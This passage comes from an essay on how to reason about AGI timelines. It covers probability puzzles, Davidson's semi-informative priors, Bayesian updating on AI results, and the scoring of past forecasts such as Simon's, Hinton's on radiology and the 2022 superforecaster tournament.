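Students did much better when the story was changed slightly, so that the desk has ten drawers, the letter is certainly in one of them, and two are locked. A third of a new group of 54 students answered correctly. In a further group of 109 students in Jerusalem, 48 solved the long-run question and 73 solved the short-run one. But when the same students went on to the bus problem, none of them in either group solved it. People evidently find it hard to apply this reasoning to a new subject, which is a good argument for doing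 the calculation when the subject is AI.

### Seven decades without AGI

Gwern Branwen, who put the chapter by Falk and colleagues online, suggested applying it to AI forecasts, with periods of time in place of drawers. In an invented example, someone in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field, gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within the next 15 decades, divided evenly among them, and a 10% chance of never arriving. Each decade therefore has a 6% chance.

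By 2026, seven of the 15 decades had passed. The long-run probability is then (15 − 7) × 0.9/(15 − 7 × 0.9), or 7.2/8.7, which is about 83%. The probability for the next decade is 0.9/8.7, or about 10%. After seventy years without AGI, this person's long-run probability has fallen by seven points, but their probability for the next ten years has risen by four. If AGI still doesn't exist in 2096, with one decade left, both probabilities will be 37.5%.

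The short-run probability rises here because the search has an end, so each failed decade leaves fewer possibilities over which to spread the 90%. Falk and colleagues describe a search without an end, in which a drunk man tries keys in the dark and can't remember which ones he has tried. Each failure makes it more likely that he has the wrong bunch but doesn't narrow down the keys that remain, so his long-run and short-run probabilities of finding the right key both fall.

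The equivalent for AI is a constant hazard rate. Suppose there was a 90% chance in 1956 that AGI was achievable, and that, if so, each year of research had a 1% chance of producing it. Seventy years without success would then have a probability of 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%, if AGI is achievable, and 100% if it isn't. The long-run probability is now 0.9 × 0.49/(0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1), or about 82%. The probability for the next year is 1% of that, or about 0.8%, down from 0.9% in 1956.

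| | Even spread over 15 decades | Constant 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run probability in 1956 | 90% | 90% |
| Long-run probability in 2026 | 83% | 82% |
| Next ten years, seen from 1956 | 6% | 8.6% |
| Next ten years, seen from 2026 | 10% | 7.8% |

Two people with these views agree almost exactly about how much seventy years of failure count against AGI in the long run, but they disagree about whether those years make success in the next decade more or less likely. The answer depends on whether research uses up the possibilities, like a search through drawers, or whether each year brings a new chance of success, unaffected by earlier failures. AI research resembles both. Companies try increasing amounts of computing power and don't need to try the smaller amounts again, but nobody has a list of the ideas still to be tried.

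### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Both examples assume that the forecaster knew from the start how hard AGI would be. Nobody did, and the failures themselves are evidence of how hard it is. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made this point in 2012 by comparing each year to the toss of a coin with an unknown weighting, where one side means "AGI arrives". If AGI had a 10% chance each year, the probability of 56 years of failure would have been only 0.3%. If it had a 1% chance, those failures would have been unsurprising. The record is therefore strong evidence against AGI being easy, but it barely helps distinguish a wait of 200 years from a wait of two million.

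Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), turned this idea into a full model. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on how much work and computing power had gone into AI, and on whether AGI existed yet. He asked what that person should believe. The model has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first year of research would succeed. Davidson's central value is 1/300, and he favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.
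- The number of *virtual successes* sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that first estimate. Davidson mostly uses one. A forecaster who starts at 1/100 and sees 100 failures then moves to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, the same forecaster would move only to 1/110.
- The *start time* is when failures begin to count, normally 1956.
- The *trial* is the unit of effort. It can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single system.

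If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). With Davidson's central values, the 64 failed years through 2020 lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364.

An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, is the same model with a first-trial probability of one half. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that under this rule, the scientists at Dartmouth would have had to expect a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Davidson chose his lower number by looking at comparable efforts, though he calls all these comparisons weak. Of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, the median took 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about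 a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year.

Davidson's central estimate is a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if each calendar year counts as a trial. It rises to 8% if trials are measured by researchers' work and to about 15% if they are measured by computing power, because both were growing fast and each year therefore contained more trials. He combined the three, gave an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100. If AGI didn't arrive by the end of 2025, the 8% falls to 4.6%, partly because fewer years are left before 2036.

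The first-trial probability matters more than anything else in the model. Epoch AI reports it as 4%, apparently confusing it with the 4% chance of AGI by 2036. A 4% first-trial probability would have given about a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 with calendar years as trials.

#### Who should be discouraged by the record

Davidson also calculated how much the failures up to 2020 should strengthen the belief that AGI is impossible. In each row of this table, the forecaster began with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible.

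| First-trial probability | Probability in 2020 that AGI is impossible |
|---|---|
| 1/300 | 23% |
| 1/100 | 29% |
| 1/20 | 52% |
| 1/10 | 67% |

An enthusiast who gave AGI a one in ten chance of arriving in the first year of research should have become a pessimist by 2020, while someone who expected it to take centuries would have learned very little by then. Seventy years without success is therefore strong evidence only against the views of people who expected AGI quickly. It also can't justify a very low short-run probability by itself. Davidson found that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have got there mainly by believing, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

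Starting the count earlier lowers the estimate much less when years are weighted by technological progress. A critic could say that people have wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC, and that thousands of failed years would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But an ancient year contained far less technological progress than a modern one, and when Davidson weighted the years accordingly, the chance rose back to about 3%.

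His model behaves like the drunk man's keys, not the desk. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait for AGI in 1956 was 299 years. Each year without AGI adds a year to the median remaining wait, so after 70 failures it is 369 years.

#### The trouble with a "first trial"

The obvious objection is that an invention's chance of success changes as the technology it depends on develops. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however many of them tried, because they had no electricity supply, vacuum pumps or theory. By the late 19th century, dozens of designs existed. The chance of success was zero for most of history and then rose steeply, so an average over all those years doesn't describe any of them. In the same way, nobody had a real chance of building AGI in 1957, and it makes little sense to ask how large that chance was. Trial and error still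 plays a part, since Thomas Edison tested thousands of filament materials with little idea which would work. But he could do that only because other people had already supplied nearly everything else he needed.

Davidson concedes that assuming a constant chance is unrealistic. He tried versions in which researchers have to complete several separate steps. In these, the chance of AGI is tiny at first, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. After about 50 years, it is within a factor of two of the chance in the simple model. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because it arises from the imaginary forecaster not knowing how many steps remain and allowing that there could be just one.

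Real forecasters know something about what AI still lacks, and Davidson shows how much this knowledge can matter. He uses the generous Laplace rule and supposes that AGI still needs some number of independent breakthroughs, each of which researchers have sought since 1956.

| Breakthroughs still missing | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

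If we learn that three breakthroughs are missing instead of one, the short-run probability falls by a factor of about 25, while the probability for 2120 falls by a factor of less than three. A convincing list of what present systems lack is therefore strong evidence against advanced AI in the next decade, but much weaker evidence against it in the next century. The table overstates this effect if the breakthroughs are related, since one discovery might then supply several of them.

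Davidson's family of models also can't describe a search with a limited number of places to look, so he tried a separate calculation that works like the desk example. It assumes that AGI takes at least 10²¹ calculations to develop, enough to run something like a human brain for two weeks. It gives an 80% chance that AGI takes no more than 10⁴¹, a rough estimate of the calculations done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. It divides the 80% evenly among the 20 tenfold steps in between, which correspond to the drawers. If the largest project so far has used 10²⁶ calculations without producing AGI, the first five drawers are empty. The long-run probability has then fallen from 80% to 75%, while the probability for the next tenfold step has risen from 4% to 5%. In 2021, Davidson used this method to estimate a 15% to 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on how fast spending grew.

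All these calculations take the view of the person in isolation, who has never seen an AI system. This is their greatest weakness, and it is deliberate. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be adjusted for what AI can do, and in late 2026 that adjustment is large. Stopping at 4.6% would ignore nearly everything that has happened in the field since he wrote.

### What a new result should change

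News about AI calls for the same kind of arithmetic with one extra step. Before looking at the result, the forecaster writes down how likely it would be in each of three cases: AGI arrives soon, AGI arrives later, and AGI never arrives. Someone might begin with 20% for AGI by 2035, 70% for later and 10% for never. Next year, researchers will test whether a new system can run a long scientific project without help. The forecaster thinks it would succeed with probability 0.6 if AGI is coming by 2035, 0.3 if it is coming later and 0.1 if it is never coming. (All of these numbers are invented.)

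For a success, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, which total 0.34. For a failure, the products are 0.08, 0.49 and 0.09, which total 0.66. Dividing each product by the total for that outcome gives the new probabilities.

| | Before the test | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 20% | 35% | 12% |
| AGI later | 70% | 62% | 74% |
| Never | 10% | 3% | 14% |
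| AGI ever | 90% | 97% | 86% |

A failure cuts the short-run probability by two fifths and the long-run probability by less than a twentieth. The probability of AGI by 2035 falls by about eight percentage points, but a little over half of that moves to "later", so the probability that AGI is ever built falls by less than four points. Disappointing models and stalled benchmarks usually have this effect, so a sceptic who was right about this year's systems has gained little evidence that AGI will never exist.

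The success's effect on the two probabilities is less lopsided than it looks. The long-run probability rises by only seven points because it started at 90%, but the probability of "never" falls by more than two thirds, from 10% to 3%. Someone who began with 60% on "never" would have had to raise their long-run probability much more after the same success.

#### When a disappointment should hit the long run harder

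The short-run probability loses a larger share of its value than the long-run probability if the bad news was more likely with AGI coming later than with AGI coming soon. If the news was more likely with AGI coming soon, the long-run probability loses the larger share. If it was equally likely in both cases, the two probabilities shrink by the same proportion, and the long-run probability loses more percentage points because it was higher to begin with.

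Scientists might one day scan a whole brain in complete detail, simulate it on a computer with ample power, and find that the simulation does nothing a brain does, even after years of corrections. This failure would be surprising if machines can match people, but expected if something about brains prevents machines from copying them. A forecaster might give it a probability of 0.3 if AGI is coming, whether by 2035 or later, and 0.9 if AGI never comes. With the same priors as before, the probability of AGI by 2035 falls from 20% to 17%, and the probability of AGI ever falls from 90% to 75%.

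Bad news about a slow route can even raise the short-run probability. A forecaster may expect language models to produce AGI by 2035 if they produce it at all, and expect brain emulation to produce it in the following century if they don't. Proof that emulation can't work would mostly lower the probability of "later". The probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so "soon" and "never" would both rise. If everyone expected a permanent ban on advanced AI research to begin in 2036, the effect would be similar, even without a rush to finish before the ban.

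A disappointing result should change someone's mind about whether advanced AI will ever be built when it contradicts their reasons for believing that it will. Those reasons are often that the brain is a physical object, that there are many possible ways to build advanced AI, and that people will keep trying. They seldom depend on this year's products, so a chatbot that can't count reliably doesn't contradict them. A sound proof that no kind of machine could be advanced AI would, and so would an enforceable and permanent halt to development.

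Five independent failures like the one in the table above would reduce the chance of AGI by 2035 to about 1% and the chance of AGI ever to about 67%. But failures usually aren't independent. Five articles about the same weakness in the same family of models are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and so are five successes that come from one new training method. Failed forecasts are mostly evidence about the people who made them.

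### Progress that one already expected

These calculations depend on how surprising the news is, which people often forget when an impressive system appears. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he had noticed people, himself included, becoming much more worried about AI when a new model was better than the last one. That is reasonable if they hadn't expected such a good model, but otherwise, he argued, they should have been that worried already.

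His subject was the risk of catastrophe, but the argument applies equally to timelines. Suppose a forecaster thinks next year's models have a 95% chance of reaching some milestone if AGI is coming by 2035, a 90% chance if it is coming later and an 80% chance if it is never coming. If the forecaster's priors for those three cases are 20%, 70% and 10%, the overall chance of reaching the milestone is 90%.

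| | Before | Milestone reached | Milestone missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| AGI ever | 90% | 91% | 80% |

Reaching the milestone would barely change the forecast, however impressive the demonstration, because the forecaster already expected it. Missing it would halve the short-run probability. Two people with different expectations can therefore rationally respond differently to the same demonstration. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote that over the previous three to five months AI agents had improved at programming faster than its members expected. That was a good reason for them to change their forecasts, but not for someone who had predicted exactly that pace.

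A rational person can still sometimes predict the direction in which their opinion will move. Before opening the first drawer, the person at the desk is 90% sure that it will be empty and that their long-run probability will fall from 80% to 78%. There is a 10% chance that they will find the letter and their probability will rise to 100%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 80%. A rational person should not expect that average to differ from their current probability.

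Carlsmith infers from this that a person should never see more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will one day double, or more than a 10% chance that it will one day be ten times as high. Otherwise their expected future probability would be higher than their present one. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2035 a 1% chance, but would raise that to 10% if a model ran a laboratory for a month, and thinks such a model has a 30% chance of appearing next year. That possibility alone contributes 3%, so the sceptic's probability today should be at least 3%. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure of AGI by 2035 should see at most a 2% chance of ever coming down to 50%.

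Carlsmith thinks people break these limits because they don't take a future system seriously until they can use it. They may say they expect machines to converse, plan and write programs, and then be astonished when one does. He gives his own estimates as an example. In 2021 he published an estimate of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2070, and 65% for the dangerous kind of AI existing by then. Together these implied that if such AI existed, he would put the risk at only about 8%. When he imagined that situation, he realised he would be far more afraid than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of a catastrophe.

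Doubters and believers can both check their probabilities by imagining future results. A doubter can ask what they would think if an AI system did a colleague's job for a year without supervision, and how likely that is by 2030. A believer can ask what they would think if the models of 2030 were only slightly better than today's. If their answers, weighted by likelihood, don't average out to their current probability, they should change it now.

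Carlsmith adds that people shouldn't use this arithmetic to protect an old opinion. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is more accurate has broken the rule, since they should have been at least 99% sure last year that they would never reach 10%. The most likely explanation is that 0.1% was a bad estimate, and staying near it for consistency would prolong the mistake.

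## Scoring old predictions

People often judge a new prediction about AI by how earlier ones turned out. Doubters cite the scientists of the 1960s who expected thinking machines within a generation, while believers cite the experts who thought computers were decades away from things they do today. Both usually rely on a summary, which may give a different date or threshold from the original. A fair scorer starts from the speaker's exact words and the year they were said, then checks separately whether the event happened by the deadline and whether it has happened since, because a forecaster who was wrong about the date may still have been right that the machine could be built.

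The roboticist Rodney Brooks scores his own predictions in a similar way. He gives each one a label, such as "by 2018" or "no earlier than 2019", and later colours it green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. A simple count of hits and misses would not show the direction of his errors.

### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate how hyped this one was. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon meant human-level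 AI.

The context of Simon's prediction probably changes less than that. Workers have a comparative advantage wherever the machines' lead over them is smallest, so they could have one in digging even if machines dug better. Simon did not predict that people would be out of work by 1980, so the fact that they still had jobs doesn't count against him. But he did predict what machines would be capable of, and in 1980 no machine could do more than a small part of human work. Machines still can't do all of it, if "any work" includes plumbing and nursing.

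In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. A critic in 1967 could rightly have said that the forecast had failed, but would have been wrong to conclude that computers would never play that well.

Some famous forecasts shouldn't be scored because their sources are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article's reliability is doubtful, since it called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's own published forecast is safer to score. He wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, that forecast failed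 in 1997, though "substantially" leaves some room for argument.

### Hinton on radiologists

In the autumn of 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. In The New Republic's fuller account, he said it was "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

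Later accounts often change Hinton's prediction. Knowable Magazine reports that he predicted computers would replace radiologists within five years, which leaves out the possibility of ten years and changes "do better than" to "replace". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives the outer limit as "10 at most", which is firmer than "it might be 10".

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis from his advice to stop training people. The advice was bad. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time, so they would still have plenty to do if a machine took it over. Some of the evidence that people cite against Hinton is irrelevant, however. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*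 (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of about 600 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are the technologists who operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

The prediction about diagnosis had clearly failed after five years. Even in 2025, according to Gans, most radiology models detected a single condition in a single type of image. General-purpose models were also far behind radiologists. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested both on 50 difficult cases, and on the CT scans radiologists were right 79% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 22%.

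Hinton's ten-year prediction came roughly true for one important part of radiology, but nobody has shown it for the whole job. In September 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba and its partners published a model that can recognise 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. The researchers compared it with 26 radiologists on CT scans from 300 patients. On average, the model did better than 23 of them and slightly worse than the other three, who were senior radiologists, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). Doctors normally also have the patient's history and laboratory results, and the test covered only the abdomen.

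The direction of Hinton's prediction held up better than his confidence did. Someone who calls a prediction "completely obvious" should lose more credit for a missed date than someone who calls it likely. According to The Decoder, Hinton has since admitted that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected the field to move faster than it did.

### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* revisits a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate. It gives the probability each group assigned to four results that AI later achieved. Three are benchmark scores, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

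| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

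One bad score doesn't prove that 2.3% was unreasonable, because events with that probability happen about once in 43 tries. The four results in the table are stronger evidence against the forecasts. Multiplying the probabilities for all four gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but this treats the results as independent. Faster progress in language models would have made all four more likely, so together they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

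The same forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. The superforecasters' median estimate for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So their mistakes about AI don't seem to come from a general habit of underrating technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

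The Metaculus estimate for the arrival of general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033. All three dates are still in the future, so none of these forecasts has failed, although people often cite them as another example of predictions that were too late. The 2049 estimate will count as too late only if such AI arrives much earlier. Still, a shift of 16 years in two years suggests that the forecasters had overlooked something in 2021. The direction alone would be weaker evidence, because even a well-calibrated forecaster would move a date earlier twice in a row about a quarter of the time.

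When a forecast looks too late, it helps to find out which step went wrong. Ajeya Cotra's detailed model put advanced AI in the 2050s, and readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed why this now seems too late. One explanation was that her figure for algorithmic progress was much too low. A reader suspected that social pressure had mattered more, and that with a better figure she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. The reply was that she had used the only study of algorithmic progress that existed. If so, her mistake came from a lack of data, and better data should correct it.

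### Is there a lasting bias?

Muehlhauser read histories of AI and old predictions in context, and found that hype had recurred less than a common argument assumes. The argument, which was his starting point, is that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic because AI has been hyped repeatedly. Hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed them as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three for human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

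Of the collection's 65 forecasts, 5 come from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man conducted in 2011 and 2012. An average error computed from the collection therefore mostly reflects those three groups.

Not everyone shared the early optimists' views. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and the AI pioneer John McCarthy failed to win over John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser guesses that if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists, he might well have believed the hype. With more than 40 hours of reading, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

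A 1972 survey is better evidence than a collection of quotations because it includes people whose predictions were not memorable enough to quote. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so most of the respondents were too early, but those who chose more than 50 years have not been proven wrong.

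Muehlhauser calls his study short and unsystematic, and he offers no rule for correcting today's forecasts. He found one large wave of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which is too little to establish a permanent bias. Forecasters in the tournament made the opposite error, but the tournament covers only a few years. A reader correcting for past errors has good reason to widen a timeline in both directions, but much less reason to shift the whole timeline later or earlier.

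### Flight, the atomic bomb and fusion

People who believe advanced AI will be built like to compare it with powered flight. In October 1903 the *New York Times* published an article called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". In a passage reproduced on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the writer reasoned that if evolution needed a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, or ten thousand for a bird with none, then mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in "one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days after the article appeared. The forecast was as much a joke as an estimate, but it had a threshold and a timeframe, and it was wildly wrong.

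Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic too. According to the same website, he predicted in 1901 that flight would take a thousand years, but in a 1908 speech he recalled saying fifty. The Wrights flew in 1903, so his prediction was 998 years too late by the website's account and 48 years too late by his own.

Leo Szilard's warning about nuclear weapons is the believers' best example of a correct prediction without a date. The letter he drafted in 1939, which Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt, was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It described a nuclear chain reaction in the near future as "almost certain" but a powerful bomb as only "conceivable", and it suggested that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but aircraft proved able to carry it.

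Doubters can point to nuclear fusion. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. No experiment got more energy out of fusion than its lasers delivered to the fuel until December 2022, and no power station yet sells electricity from fusion. Bhabha's date was badly wrong, but physicists haven't concluded that fusion power is impossible. Stars show that fusion is physically possible, as human brains show that intelligence is, but we can't infer from either when people will build the technology.

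These cases don't show how often such predictions come true, because people picked them after learning the result. If a thousand people each predict something that has a 2% chance of happening, about twenty will be right, and a book about those twenty would make them look unusually good at forecasting. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made this point about a book that had predicted the peaceful fall of the Soviet Union, noting that many people make predictions and the public mostly hears about the successes. Lists of sceptics who were proved wrong have the same problem, because people rarely remember the sceptics who correctly said that a machine would not work. Estimating the success rate requires choosing the predictions before checking the results, for example by taking every forecast a magazine published in one year.

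### Warnings that come before the danger

A repeated warning can look like a string of failed forecasts. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

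The doctor warned only that the smaller doses might kill the patient. Suppose the doctor saw a 5% chance of death at 100 mg, 10% at 250 mg and 15% at 500 mg. The chance of surviving all three doses was 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 73%, so the doctor expected the patient to survive them. Alexander concludes that "this will happen eventually, and it might happen now" is not a failed prediction if nothing happens now.

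Alexander sees the same mistake in debates about AI. Critics say that safety researchers panicked about models trained with 10²³ calculations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and were wrong every time. The researchers were wrong if they said that a particular size would be dangerous, but the safe results count very little against them if they said only that each new size might be dangerous and was worth checking. In the comments on the essay, one reader asked for a specific person who had made a failed prediction of this kind, and even a critic of Alexander's argument admitted not knowing where to find one.

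Alexander sets a limit with an invented character, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators. Her case differs from the doctor's because every drug becomes toxic at some dose, but nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election. Her confidence also matters. Suppose you think a dictatorship is almost impossible, she gives it a 90% chance, and you trust her as much as yourself, so your estimate is 45%. After three normal terms, your estimate should fall to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, the same three terms would have lowered your trust in her only from 50% to about 48.5%.

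The best reply is that this reasoning could protect any belief. Some Christians hold that the Rapture is inevitable and that nobody can know the day, and they too can explain away every year in which it doesn't happen. One critic objected that Alexander assumes what is in dispute when he treats the danger as certain to come eventually. Satya Benson, a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, asked when someone who mistakenly believes that something is inevitable should stop believing it.

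An answer that appears to be Alexander's own uses the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. Someone starts out almost certain that Castro is mortal, with the usual chance of dying at each age. If Castro were still alive at 110, that would be only slight evidence that he was immortal, since a very few mortals live that long. If he were alive at 150, the evidence would be strong, because an ordinary man would almost certainly have died long before. The more likely a belief made success by a given date, the more a failure by that date counts against it. Another reader gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen, and thinks it equally likely on each of the next 1,000 days. One day without the event should barely change their estimate, but after 990 such days it should be about 50%, by the same reasoning as with the letter in the desk.

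This is a good answer where mortality tables exist, but none exists for AGI. When a reader raised this, another replied that people can still write down their own distribution, although it isn't obvious whether it should run over years, computing power or training data. The choice matters because someone who counts years since 1956 may see AGI as a Castro of 110, while someone who counts computing power may see a Castro who has barely reached middle age. A believer could always draw up a new table in which AGI isn't overdue yet, so the answer works only for people who write their table down in advance and keep to it.

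### What an undated claim can offer instead

In the 1961 discussion, Minsky said he would bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" His complaint applies to every prediction without a deadline, because no amount of waiting can prove it wrong.

The philosopher Karl Popper described the logic behind this in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "there is a black swan somewhere". Similarly, a single machine would refute "nobody will ever build AGI", but no number of years without one would refute "somebody will eventually build AGI". The first claim is therefore easier to test, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. For example, it is sensible to believe that somebody will one day live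 to 130, though no amount of waiting could refute it.

A person who makes an undated prediction can still give other people something to check:

- **Predictions about the way there.** These need a deadline and an agreed judge. For example, the 2022 tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
- **A date by which their confidence would fall.** Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance of ever arriving and thinks that, if it does, there is a 50% chance of arrival by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2150. If it hasn't arrived by 2060, they should be at 82%. If it hasn't arrived by 2150, they should be at 47%.
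- **Results that would change their mind.** One would be a long period in which researchers had a hundred times more computing power and their systems hardly improved.

In the 1970s, McCarthy estimated that AI would take "five to 500 years". He could have made this estimate testable by saying how likely he thought it was that AI would arrive within the first fifty years.

Accurate short-term predictions are limited evidence that someone can judge the long term. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. If a believer in advanced AI makes predictions for 2030 that come true, this supports the reasoning behind them, but the believer may be no better than anyone else at judging the next century.

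### Three predictions scored

| | Simon, 1960 | Hinton, 2016 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Machines can do any work that a person can | Deep learning does better than radiologists | AI performs at gold-medal level in the Mathematical Olympiad |
| Deadline | 1980 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | 2025 |
| Probability | Not stated, but he wrote as if certain | Not stated, but "completely obvious" | 2.3% |
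| Result at the deadline | Not reached | Not reached in 2021; by 2026, reached for most radiologists tested on abdominal CT scans | Reached in July 2025 |
| Error | Too early by at least 46 years | Too early by about five years for abdominal scans, and by more for the whole field | Too pessimistic, with a Brier score of 0.95 |
| Common misreading | Everyone would be out of work by 1980 | Radiologists would lose their jobs within five years | AI would never win gold |
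| Mainly evidence about | Simon's judgement of dates | Hinton's overconfidence, and his knowledge of what radiologists do | The forecasters' sense of how fast AI was improving |
| Bearing on whether AGI will ever exist | Very little | Very little | Slightly in favour |
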